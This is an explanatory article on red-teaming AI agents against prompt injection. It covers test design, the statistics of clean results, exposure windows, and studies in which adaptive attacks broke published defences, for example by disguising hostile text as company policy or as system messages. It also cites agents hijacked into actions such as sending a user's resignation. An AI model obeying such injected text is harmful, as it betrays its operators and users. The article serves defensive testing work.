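# Adversarial testing of behavioural controls on deployed AI agents, and the cost of testing late

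## What behavioural controls are and how prompt injection works against them

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as sending mail, running code and changing records. Organisations limit what their agents may do, and many of these limits are behavioural controls, which hold only if the model behaves as intended. The simplest kind is a written instruction to the agent. Adversarial testing checks whether such controls hold when someone tries to break them. The main threat is prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator (the organisation running the agent) or its user. Prompt injection ranks first on the list of risks for language-model applications kept by OWASP, a software security body (Microsoft, 2025).

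A hypothetical email assistant at an accounting firm reads an employee's inbox, searches the shared files, and writes and sends replies. The firm has given it one strict rule, which is never to send client files outside the company. The assistant has every permission it needs to break that rule. It can open client files because summarising them is part of its job, and it can write to outsiders because most of the firm's correspondence is with them.

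### Behavioural and enforced controls

The rule about client files is in the system prompt, the instructions that an operator puts in front of every conversation. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the company's in-house attack team encountered rules of this sort more often than any other attempt at protection. The model's developer can also train it to refuse certain requests, whoever makes them. Classifiers, which are models trained to label text as suspect or harmless, can scan emails before the assistant reads them or scan its replies before they are sent. Microsoft trained its classifier, Prompt Shields, on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating it as new techniques appear. Finally, the operator can have a second language model judge whether an email looks like an attack or whether the assistant is about to do something it shouldn't.

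All of these controls stop some attacks. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says, without giving counts, that most of the attempts to steal data through ChatGPT known to the company fail because training leads the model to refuse. But each control depends on a model's decision, which can differ between runs on the same text. OpenAI describes a hostile email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that worked in half of the test runs with one particular user request.

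An enforced control is a limit that ordinary software imposes whatever the model decides. The accounting firm's mail server could refuse any message that carries a client file to an outside address. The IT department could remove the assistant's permission to open client folders, run it in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment), or block its network connections to all but a few approved destinations. Microsoft makes the same distinction between "probabilistic" defences, which lower the odds that an attack succeeds, and "deterministic" ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. The guarantee covers only that attack, so a server that checks attachments won't catch an assistant that copies the figures from a client file into the body of a message. Removing the assistant's access to client folders prevents it from leaking them but also stops it from summarising them. Microsoft prefers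 deterministic defences where possible but uses both kinds because, it says, detecting injections deterministically is an unsolved problem.

Human approval falls between the two. Suppose the assistant can draft a message but only the employee can send it, as with the drafting feature of Microsoft's Copilot in Outlook. The software enforces the pause, and no text in an email can remove it. But the pause only helps if the employee pays attention, which nobody can guarantee. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users of the company's coding agent stop looking closely at what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests.

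That figure is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks. Most of the requests probably concerned safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, and the company published the number to explain why it was changing the default away from manual review. An approval rate also doesn't measure how many bad requests reviewers stop, which is what makes them useful. Still, Microsoft, in its guidance for developers, treats verification by the user as the last line of defence. Where the model chooses when to ask for approval, even the pause for review is a behavioural control.

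### Why injected text works

When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the software around the model assembles one long text containing the system prompt, descriptions of the available tools, the employee's request and the emails themselves. The model processes this text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. If it produces a command to the mail tool, the software carries it out. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, that inside the model there is only ever the next token. Nothing in the process fixes which parts of the text are orders and which are material to work on.

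Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field, and a careless program pastes them into its own query and runs them. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which hand the database the query and the user's input separately, so that the database never runs the input as a command. Willison (2022) drew the parallel when he proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a blog post of 12 September 2022. The day before, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, abandoned a translation task because the passage it was translating contained a contrary instruction. Willison hoped for a model that would accept instructions and data as separate inputs. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture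 of language models. David C thinks, for the same reason, that programmers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as thoroughly as they can prevent SQL injection.

Developers try to teach models to distinguish instructions from data by training them to rank the operator's instructions above anything in the data, and by marking the data. Microsoft's marking technique, Spotlighting, puts random delimiters around an outside document, inserts a symbol between all its words, or encodes the whole text. The system prompt then tells the model not to obey anything inside the marked part. This makes injection harder, but the marks and the instruction about them are also just text in the sequence. David C describes all such methods as laying this distinction over a technology that lacks it.

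A judge has the same difficulty, because it also has to read hostile text. Willison reproduced an early example in which the attack also misled the model meant to detect it. Judges are still worth having. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMail-Inject* that attackers in a public contest needed five to six times as many attempts against a judge as against text classifiers.

The firm could not order its assistant to ignore every request in an email, because the assistant's job includes handling requests such as a client asking to move a meeting or a colleague asking for last year's invoice. OpenAI reports that the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories, more than blunt commands. A filter therefore has to judge whether a businesslike email is deceptive, often without the context needed to tell.

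Goodside's examples were direct prompt injection, in which the attacker is the user and enters the hostile text. For example, an employee might talk the email assistant into sending a client list to his private address. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the text in material that the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or the result of a tool. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing chatbot and their own test applications. They already counted email assistants among the possible targets. Indirect injection is more worrying for the accounting firm because the attacker needs only an employee's email address, with no account, password or contact with the assistant.

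The meaning of "prompt injection" varies. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the term only for cases where a third party misleads the model. Ho calls direct attacks jailbreaks in a Microsoft article, *Safeguarding AI against 'jailbreaks' and other prompt attacks*. Willison's original cases were direct, so the broader sense, which covers both direct and indirect attacks, is older.

In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and concludes that designers should limit what a confused model can do. He passes on one proposal, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person has. Under this proposal, because the accounting firm would not let a stranger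 mail out client files, ordinary software would prevent its assistant from doing so while it handled a stranger's email.

### What a test case contains

Functional testing checks only that the agent does its job. The email assistant can pass such tests every day for a year without anything trying to make it break its rule about client files. In red-team testing, people or programs deliberately try to make a system break its rules. Each test case specifies a user task, an entry point for hostile text, a forbidden action, and a rule for deciding whether the action occurred.

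| | Functional test | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|
| User task | Summarise this morning's unread mail | The same |
| Entry point | None; the inbox holds ordinary mail | One unread email from an outside sender |
| Forbidden action | None | Sending a client file to an outside address |
| Deciding rule | Does the summary cover every unread email? | Does the mail log show a client file going to an outside address? |

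Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a test environment on this plan. Each of its four simulated settings pairs every user task with every attacker goal. The office setting has 40 tasks and 6 goals, which make 240 test cases, and the first version had 629 cases across all four settings. Without the hostile text, each user task is an ordinary functional test. AgentDojo scores the outcome with ordinary code that inspects the mailbox, calendar or bank account after the agent has finished. It doesn't use a language model as scorer, because an injection good enough to fool the agent might fool the scorer too. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that AgentDojo also gives the agent each attacker goal as a plain request from the user. If the agent can't carry out the action even then, its failure to do so under attack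 is no evidence that its controls work.

The rule for deciding whether an attack succeeded needs care. Suppose a hostile email gets the assistant to send a client file, but the mail server blocks the message. No file has left the company, but the behavioural control has failed, and a tester who looks only at delivered mail will miss it. Abdelnabi and colleagues, whose contest also simulated an email assistant, therefore recorded separately whether the assistant's search retrieved the hostile email, whether a defence detected it, and whether the model called the mail tool with the right details. They counted an attack as successful only if it got through every stage. An attack success rate, which is successful attacks divided by attempts, means little without knowing what the testers counted as an attempt and as a success.

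A demonstration in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) shows how much a functional test can miss. Atlas is a web browser with a built-in agent. The user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the inbox contained a hostile email. The agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive and never wrote the reply. Without the hostile email, the same request would have tested only whether the agent could draft a reply.

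In that demonstration, nobody stole a password or broke into a server, which is what testers of ordinary software usually look for. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) proposes counting behaviour induced by an attacker as a successful penetration on four conditions: the attacker has a feasible path, the testers have stated what they assume the attacker can do, the behaviour is observable, and it violates an objective of the system. These conditions exclude ordinary mistakes, such as the email assistant attaching the wrong file with no attacker involved, which the firm would need to fix but would not count as a red-team finding.

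Red-team tests also differ in whether the attack changes in response to the defence. A fixed test suite is a set of cases that testers rerun unchanged. An adaptive attacker changes the attack after seeing how the defence responds. The program that found the resignation attack was adaptive, because it tried each candidate on a simulation of the agent and used the result to revise the attack. A regression test reruns a test the agent once failed, to check that the fix still holds after a change such as a new version of the model.

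### Weakness live, found and fixed

Suppose the accounting firm's records show these dates, again invented:

- 2 March: the firm switches the assistant on. A hostile email can already make it send out client files, so the weakness is live.
- 14 September: the firm's first red-team test finds the weakness.
- 28 September: the firm puts a fix in place.

The exposure window is the time between a weakness going live and being fixed. Here it lasted 210 days, and for 196 of them the firm did not know about the weakness. Late discovery means finding a weakness long after it went live, although a test could have found it earlier. If the September test used a kind of attack that was public knowledge in February, a test before launch could have caught the weakness, so the discovery was late. If the technique first appeared in August, the firm found the weakness fairly quickly. Microsoft advises developers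 to assess the risk of indirect injection while they are still designing the system, before the exposure window opens.

The window measures how long an attack is possible, but it doesn't measure damage. The firm might receive no hostile emails in all 210 days, or it might lose a file on the first day. A window can also open after launch, when a new tool, a model update or wider file access creates a weakness in an assistant that has run safely for months.

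Real cases seldom come with all three dates. Fortune (2025) reported on 23 October that social media users were already showing successful injections against Atlas. On 22 December OpenAI announced that it had retrained the browser's agent and strengthened other safeguards after its own testing uncovered a new class of attacks. It did not say when it discovered them or whether the launch version was vulnerable to them. Nothing links these attacks to the October examples either, so the length of that exposure window is unknown.

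The date the window closed can be uncertain too. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a way of leaking data through images in a model's output, Microsoft blocked the leak in software. A block of that kind closes the route on the day it takes effect. Retraining makes an agent more resistant but doesn't guarantee that the next variant of an attack will fail. If the accounting firm's fix of 28 September was one more sentence in the system prompt, the firm can record that date, but only further attacks on the assistant can show whether the window closed then.

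## What a test result can show, and how testing frequency affects delay

Suppose that after its fix of 28 September the accounting firm tests the assistant with 300 hostile emails, and the assistant doesn't send out a single client file. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote around 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, and no number of failed attacks proves that the next one will fail. But the firm can use the 300 results to calculate a limit on how often such attacks can succeed.

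### What a clean result rules out

Suppose each hostile email succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n emails all fail is (1 − p)^n. If p were 1%, 300 emails would all fail with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. So after 300 clean trials the firm can reject success rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but it can't reject lower rates. For other sample sizes, solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives an upper bound on p of about 3/n when p is small.

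Doctors know this as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to fellow surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero mortality in their keyhole operations. A surgeon with 60 operations and no deaths has shown only that the risk of death is probably below 5%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from the research arm of the security company APIsec, applies the rule to AI test suites. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, its failure rate on such prompts is probably below 0.57%, or one in 174. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a harmful answer, and lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000. The largest of the eight public suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 cases.

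Kaur argues, against people who dismiss safety tests, that a clean result can be strong evidence when failures are fairly common. A run of 520 clean trials is about 14 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.5% than if it is 1%. If both rates are ten times smaller, the same run is only 1.3 times as likely under the lower one, so it does little to distinguish them. The amount of evidence needed depends on how harmful a mistake would be. An operator who considers a bad launch 100 times as harmful as a needless delay, and who starts with even odds between 1% and 0.5%, would need 915 clean trials.

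Kaur also calculates that, at the 1% level, a clean run of 520 trials provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one failure. A 1% failure rate should produce about five failures in 520 trials, so a single failure is also evidence of a lower rate. If the accounting firm finds one email that reliably extracts a client file, it has something to fix, whatever the overall failure rate.

### What the trials have to represent

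The 3/n bound assumes independent trials, and testers usually have fewer of those than test cases. They tend to write a few basic attacks and vary the wording, so the variants of one attack often succeed or fail together. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per attack and ρ is the correlation between their results. If the firm's 300 emails were 12 attacks in 25 wordings each, a correlation of only 0.1 would make them equivalent to about 88 independent trials and raise the bound from 1% to roughly 3.4%. If the 25 wordings always succeeded or failed together, the firm would have only 12 independent trials, and its bound would be 22%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and prefers to model the correlation directly.

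What the tester counts also matters. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. Anthropic gave the model 328 harmful prompts, sampled five responses to each, and reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, but readers can't calculate the rate per response because the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

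A clean result covers only attacks like the ones in the test. If none of the firm's 300 emails hid its text in an attachment, the result gives no upper bound on how often attacks through attachments would succeed. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from chatbot users, and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic that could be used to measure this.

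A test may also record zero failures because the testers did not look hard enough. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers to ask how thorough the detection methods were when a study reports no harms. For instance, a firm that checked only delivered mail would miss any client files that an agent tried to send but the mail server blocked.

### Attackers who don't choose at random

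The bound assumes that emails are picked at random, but an adaptive attacker uses earlier responses to choose the next one. Suppose that exactly one of 10,000 possible hostile emails works, and that it works every time. A tester who tries 300 at random will miss it 97% of the time and report a bound of 1%, which is correct for random emails. But if each response from the assistant let an attacker rule out half of the remaining candidates, 14 attempts would be enough to find the one that works. Real responses are seldom so informative, but any useful feedback makes the bound a poor guide to the attacker's chances.

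The firm can hire adaptive attackers of its own, but an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each shaped by the last, has run only one trial in Kaur's terms, because the attempts are neither independent nor alike. A new trial requires a different attacker who shares no knowledge with the previous ones. If ten such campaigns all failed, the success rate could still be as high as 26% per campaign, and that limit would apply only to attackers of similar skill and patience.

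One good campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of random prompts. Suppose a team breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of sound ones. If it fails to break a system, the odds that the system is weak fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts with a failure rate of 0.1% on a weak model and 0.05% on a sound one would need about 4,400 clean trials to match this. But a high attack success rate doesn't by itself make a good test. If a second team breaks 90% of weak systems and 85% of sound ones, five failed campaigns in a row by that team provide less evidence than one by the first team.

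To know how much a failed campaign shows, the tester has to measure how often the team succeeds against a system with a known weakness. The accounting firm can use the version of its assistant from before 28 September. AI laboratories routinely build such models, according to Kaur, but almost none report how often their attackers break them. Allahbakhsh and colleagues want test reports to state the attacker's capability and how often attacks succeed, because a behavioural failure may not recur on every run.

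### How small chances add up

Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.5%, that chance is about 39% for 100 attempts and 78% for 300. The firm's clean test ruled out only rates above 1%, so p could be 0.5%. If p were exactly 1%, an attacker who sent as many emails as the firm had tested would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

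The formula fails when the attempts are not independent, and a shared cause is enough to make them dependent. For example, hostile emails might fool each of two assistants 0.5% of the time on average. Every email has a 0.5% chance of fooling the first assistant on each try, while one email in 200 always fools the second and the rest never do. An attacker who writes a fresh email at random for each of 100 attempts has a 39% chance of at least one success against each assistant. An attacker who picks one email at random and sends it 100 times still has a 39% chance against the first assistant, but only a 0.5% chance against the second.

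Measured behaviour lies between these extremes. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found that, for jailbreak attempts on 159 HarmBench prompts, the success rate for each prompt followed the formula for independent attempts. For most models, the average success rate across all prompts approached 100% much more slowly, because some prompts were far less likely than others to succeed on any one attempt.

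*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this pattern to predict the share of prompts still unbroken after N attempts per prompt. It multiplies the share unbroken after n attempts by (n/N)^α, where α is smaller if more of the prompts are very resistant. Suppose 100 attempts per prompt break 60% of the prompts, and α is 0.4. After 1,000 attempts per prompt, 0.40 × 0.1^0.4, or 16%, should remain unbroken. If all the prompts had been equally hard, practically none would.

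In experiments by Feng and colleagues, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by an average of 1.66 or 1.25 percentage points (the paper gives both figures), compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The value of α applies only to one combination of attack, model, judge and set of prompts, so a firm couldn't use it for new attacks. Feng and colleagues also found that a test with one attempt per prompt can rank attacks wrongly. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, one method did worse than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth.

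Agents add further ways for one attack attempt to affect the next. An assistant with a memory may carry the effect of one hostile email into the next conversation. A firm that blocks a sender after ten suspicious emails ends the series early, and an attacker who learns from failures does better than the formula predicts. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) notes that records of agents' actions violate the independence assumption of standard statistical guarantees. It mentions methods whose bounds hold whenever the tester chooses to stop, but none that also handles behaviour that changes over time and components that fail together.

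### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Running a test case once can miss a rare failure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, and repeated each request many times. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its most probable answer to each. After 10,000 sampled answers per request, it had complied at least once with 74% of them. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

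Running each case ten thousand times is expensive, so Angell and colleagues developed a method that needs fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activity to make a copy that misbehaves more often, sample from the copy, and weight each harmful answer by the original's probability of giving it divided by the copy's. Suppose the copy gives 50 harmful answers in 500 samples, and the original is a thousand times less likely to give each of them. The original's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. On their benchmarks, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than testing the original directly.

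This method requires access to the model's internals, which operators who rent a model usually don't have. It also estimates the risk of only one request at a time, and Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change that risk by several orders of magnitude.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that a deployed model receives far more requests than its testers can write. If request i causes a failure with probability p_i, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n). For example, if ten of 1,000 emails each have a 1% chance of causing a failure and the others each have a 1 in 100,000 chance, the chance of at least one failure is 10.5%. For the ten risky emails alone, it is 9.6%. A forecast therefore depends mostly on the riskiest few requests in a large deployment, which a small test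 may not include.

Jones and colleagues estimate the failure probability p of every request in a test set, take the ten highest, and extend the trend, which is close to a straight line when they plot −log(−log p) against the logarithm of the number of requests. Suppose the worst of 100 emails succeeds once in 10,000 (10⁴) tries, and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 1,000 (10³). The exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. If it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in emails, the worst of 10,000 will succeed about once in 178 tries (an exponent of 2.25), and the worst of 100,000 about once in 49 (about 1.69). The firm could foresee a serious weakness without having seen any email that works reliably.

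When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the truth. The share was 72% across all the sizes they tried. A tenfold error still makes a large difference to an operator. If an email is forecast to succeed in 0.5% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 39%, but that chance would be 5% if the true rate were 0.05%, and 99% if it were 5%.

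They also assumed that attackers don't adapt and that test requests come from the same source as later ones. Their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests. The trend is based on ten values, so a different test set can change the forecast considerably. For the accounting firm, such a forecast would be most useful when known kinds of hostile email arrive in greater numbers. The firm couldn't use it to anticipate a technique that nobody has thought of yet.

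### How long a weakness goes unnoticed

A weakness can also appear the day after a test. If the firm tests every T months and an update creates a weakness at a random moment between two tests, the average wait until the next test is T/2 months. This is a standard result in *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, a textbook on machine maintenance.

But the next test may miss the weakness. If each test finds it with the same probability d, regardless of earlier results, the firm needs 1/d tests on average to find it. The tests after the first add an average of T(1/d − 1) months to the wait, so the expected delay is T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2).

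Quarterly tests that find the weakness half the time (d = 0.5) give an average delay of 3 × (2 − 0.5), or 4.5 months. Monthly tests of the same quality reduce this to 1.5 months. Quarterly tests with d = 0.9 reduce it to about 1.8 months, so the firm could reduce the delay almost as much by improving its tests as by running three times as many. Some weaknesses last much longer than the average. With d = 0.5, four tests in a row miss one in 16.

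A longer delay gives an attacker more chances. If the firm receives 20 hostile emails a month, each with a 0.5% chance of success, then 90 arrive in 4.5 months, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 36%. Over 1.5 months, that chance is 14%. The exposure window also includes the time needed for a fix, which took the firm two weeks. The firm can shorten the window by testing immediately after every update instead of waiting for the next scheduled test. This removes the initial wait of T/2, so with quarterly follow-up tests and d = 0.5, the average delay falls from 4.5 months to 3.

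### Why the same tests keep missing the same weaknesses

A fixed test suite usually misses the same weaknesses each time it is run, but the delay formula assumes that every run has a fresh chance of finding them. For example, a suite that contains no hostile attachments will miss a weakness in attachment handling in March, and again in June, September and December.

Engineers who test safety valves have the same difficulty. A valve that shuts down a plant in an emergency normally stands open, and closing it fully for a test stops production. Operators therefore sometimes close it only 15% of the way, which can show whether it is stuck but not whether it would close completely. In their lecture slides *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, Rausand and Lundteigen warn that faults a test cannot reveal may stay hidden for the system's whole life, unless an overhaul or a real emergency reveals them. They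 also note that engineers use "coverage" both for the share of faults that a test can reveal and for the chance that it reveals a given fault. The delay formula requires the chance of revealing a given fault, but the coverage of a fixed suite is closer to a share of faults.

Suppose the firm's suite can find half of all weaknesses, and the rest can't be found until testers devise new attacks. Under a formula adapted from the one Rausand and Lundteigen give for valves with periodic overhauls, the average delay is half the interval between reruns for weaknesses the suite can find, and half the interval between new attacks for the rest. This generously assumes that the new attacks find everything the suite missed.

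| Fixed suite rerun | New attacks devised | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Every 3 months | Every 24 months | 6.75 months |
| Every month | Every 24 months | 6.25 months |
| Every 3 months | Every 12 months | 3.75 months |
| Never | Every 12 months | 6 months |

Running the suite three times as often cuts the delay by two weeks, while devising new attacks twice as often cuts it by three months. Dropping the suite would still be a mistake, because it quickly catches regressions, such as an old weakness that returns with a new version of the model. The firm needs both frequent tests for weaknesses it already knows how to look for and new tests for the others, because more of one doesn't make up for too little of the other.

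Repetition does help when a test case only occasionally triggers the failure, as in the experiments by Angell and colleagues. Suppose a hostile email in the suite succeeds 1% of the time. If the firm runs it once a quarter, d is 0.01, and the expected delay is 3 × (100 − 0.5) months, or almost 25 years. If it runs the email 300 times each quarter, d rises to 0.95 and the delay falls to about 1.7 months. But those 300 runs give no information about an email that isn't in the suite.

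A fixed suite can also become less informative as developers fix what it finds. A model trained to refuse the suite's attacks may have learned little beyond their wording, and a year of clean reruns wouldn't show whether it can resist other attacks. Kaur therefore recommends that testers report the success rates of known and new attacks separately, and that independent bodies keep some test cases private so that developers can't train on them.

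## Controlled experiments: fixed attack sets and attackers who adapt

Researchers can compare known and new attacks in a laboratory, where they control the agent, its tools and the attacker. Many of these experiments use AgentDojo, a test environment published by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2024, or follow its design. Its tools are simulated, so an email from the agent reaches nobody and a bank transfer only changes a number in a file.

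### Scoring security and completed work

Experimenters record both whether the attack succeeded and whether the agent finished the user's task, because an agent could block every attack by refusing to do anything. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested PromptGuard, a classifier that discards a whole tool result if any of it looks suspicious. Against one kind of attack on a small agent, only 0.24% of attempts succeeded. But the agent finished just 16% of its users' tasks under that attack, compared with 64% when nobody attacked it. At the accounting firm, a filter like this could discard a whole morning's email because one message was hostile.

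In *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, Zhu and Yang (2026) warn that when buyers compare models, a weak agent may look safe only because it can't do what the attacker wants. A more capable model may remove that accidental protection. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a Google DeepMind report, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack.

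### How AgentDojo has aged

AgentDojo comes with ready-made attacks, and researchers have added others from the literature. Some of these no longer work on recent models. He et al. ran five fixed attacks against Qwen3.6-27B, an open model released in 2026, with no added defence. Two attacks failed in all 420 of their test cases. The other three succeeded in 27% to 33% of theirs. A tester who had used only the two failed attacks would have reported a perfect score for a model that needed more protection.

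Fixed attacks also no longer show which defence is stronger. In tests on the same Qwen model, He and colleagues compared two versions trained to resist injection, their own and a rival called SecOPD. The five fixed attacks succeeded about 0.5% of the time on average against each version. The researchers then used a search program that kept rewriting its attack, making up to 248 attempts on each of 40 tasks. It broke SecOPD on 12 tasks and their own version on two.

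A defence's score can depend as much on the choice of attacks and model as on the defence itself. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that Spotlighting, Microsoft's technique for marking outside text, let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's own attacks. In a study by He and colleagues, which used a small Qwen model and a different set of fixed attacks, an average of 29% got through, only four percentage points below the rate with no defence.

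AgentDojo's tasks have stayed useful longer than its attacks, and researchers still use them with attacks of their own. AgentDyn, a newer test environment, extends AgentDojo with shopping, software and household tasks. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, extended AgentDojo for a joint red-team exercise with its British counterpart. NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect* describes that version of the software.

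### What more attempts reveal

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute published its evaluation of indirect prompt injection against agents, which it calls agent hijacking, in NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Many evaluations at the time tried each attack once. When the institute repeated its attacks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*.

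Sending the same text again makes poor use of extra attempts, because the attacker learns nothing from the failures. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker that did learn. The researchers put three secrets in a chatbot's system prompt and had a language model write ten attacks per round, partly by reworking the earlier attacks that had come closest. After 25 rounds, or 250 attacks, none of the defended chatbots had revealed all three secrets. The researchers then continued for up to 500 rounds. Five defences, all of which depended at least partly on a model's judgement, had a critical leak, at rounds 39, 49, 84, 247 and 277.

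In the long campaigns, the attacker usually got nothing, or harmless fragments of the instructions, before extracting the secrets in a single round. A tester who stopped after 200 rounds would have seen no serious leak from two of the five defences and might have approved both. The 3/n bound didn't apply to those 2,000 failed attacks because they weren't independent trials.

Deep and colleagues conclude that every defence relying on the model eventually broke and that only an output filter held, but their results are less clear-cut. The filter blocked any response that contained text from the system prompt, and the experiment recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks. That result was close to guaranteed, because the scoring program looked for leaks in much the same way, by searching the response for the exact secrets. Both the filter and the scoring program could have missed a secret revealed in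 altered form.

When the researchers combined all their defences except the output filter, 5,000 attacks produced 23 small leaks. The worst scored 0.1, and a single secret would have scored 0.3, so none revealed a secret. This result comes from one campaign, and part of the combination was ordinary pattern-matching software, but it doesn't fit the claim that every such defence broke. The study comes partly from Swept AI, which sells the kind of verification the study recommends. It also tested whether a chatbot would leak secrets, not how an agent uses tools. Its best evidence is about the length of tests, since defences that looked adequate after 250 attacks later failed against the same attacker.

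### Attacks designed for twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The researchers chose an attack method for each defence and gave it plenty of computing power. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

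In all the automated methods, a program repeatedly proposes hostile text, tries it on the defended model, scores the result and uses the score to write the next version. In a genetic search, a language model rewrites the most promising candidates, and the program keeps the best of the new ones. Reinforcement learning changes the attacking model so that it becomes more likely to produce text that has worked. A gradient method uses the target's internal calculations to choose changes to the text, though Nasr and colleagues found this less reliable for language models. They also held a contest for human attackers, who succeeded in every case they were given.

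The results for the defences against prompt injection show which assumptions failed:

| Defence | Assumption | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which mark outside text or repeat the user's request | The model will ignore an attack if it has a clear view of its real task | Above 95% for both |
| StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, which train the model on example attacks | Future attacks will resemble the examples | 100% and 96% |
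| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor and PIGuard, which are separate detectors | Hostile text looks different from ordinary text | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| MELON, which runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | An attack will have the same effect in both runs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Repeating the user's request didn't help when the hostile text presented the attacker's action as a step needed to fulfil it. The agent was still working on the right task but was wrong about what the task required. The detectors had trouble with text that read like routine company policy. A stricter detector would catch more of this text but would also block more genuine business messages, and Nasr and colleagues report that detectors already raised more false alarms than the other defences.

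Fixed attacks greatly understated Meta-SecAlign's vulnerability. The reported attack success rate was 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the genetic search reached 96% in the same environment. Training had taught the model to resist the example attacks but left it open to attacks that imitated messages from the system. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed. Generating new attacks against the classifiers throughout training did protect them.

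However, the rise from 2% to 96% comes partly from more attempts, not only from better attacks. A fixed attack usually gets one attempt at each task, while a search gets many and needs only one success. A defence that stopped 99% of independent attempts would still fail on 92% of tasks if the attacker had 250 attempts at each. The 96% therefore shows that a determined attacker can find a way through, but Meta-SecAlign may still help against a single hostile email. Nasr and colleagues set out to learn whether each defence could be broken, rather than how hard that would be. They still recommend detectors as one layer of protection, because detectors stop unsophisticated attacks.

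The MELON results better indicate how much knowing the design helps an attacker, because the defence and the type of search stayed the same. An attacker who didn't know how MELON worked used trial and error to find text that evaded it, and succeeded 76% of the time. Full knowledge of the published design raised the success rate by 19 percentage points. Keeping the design secret would have helped a little but not made the defence safe.

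### Google's tests of Gemini

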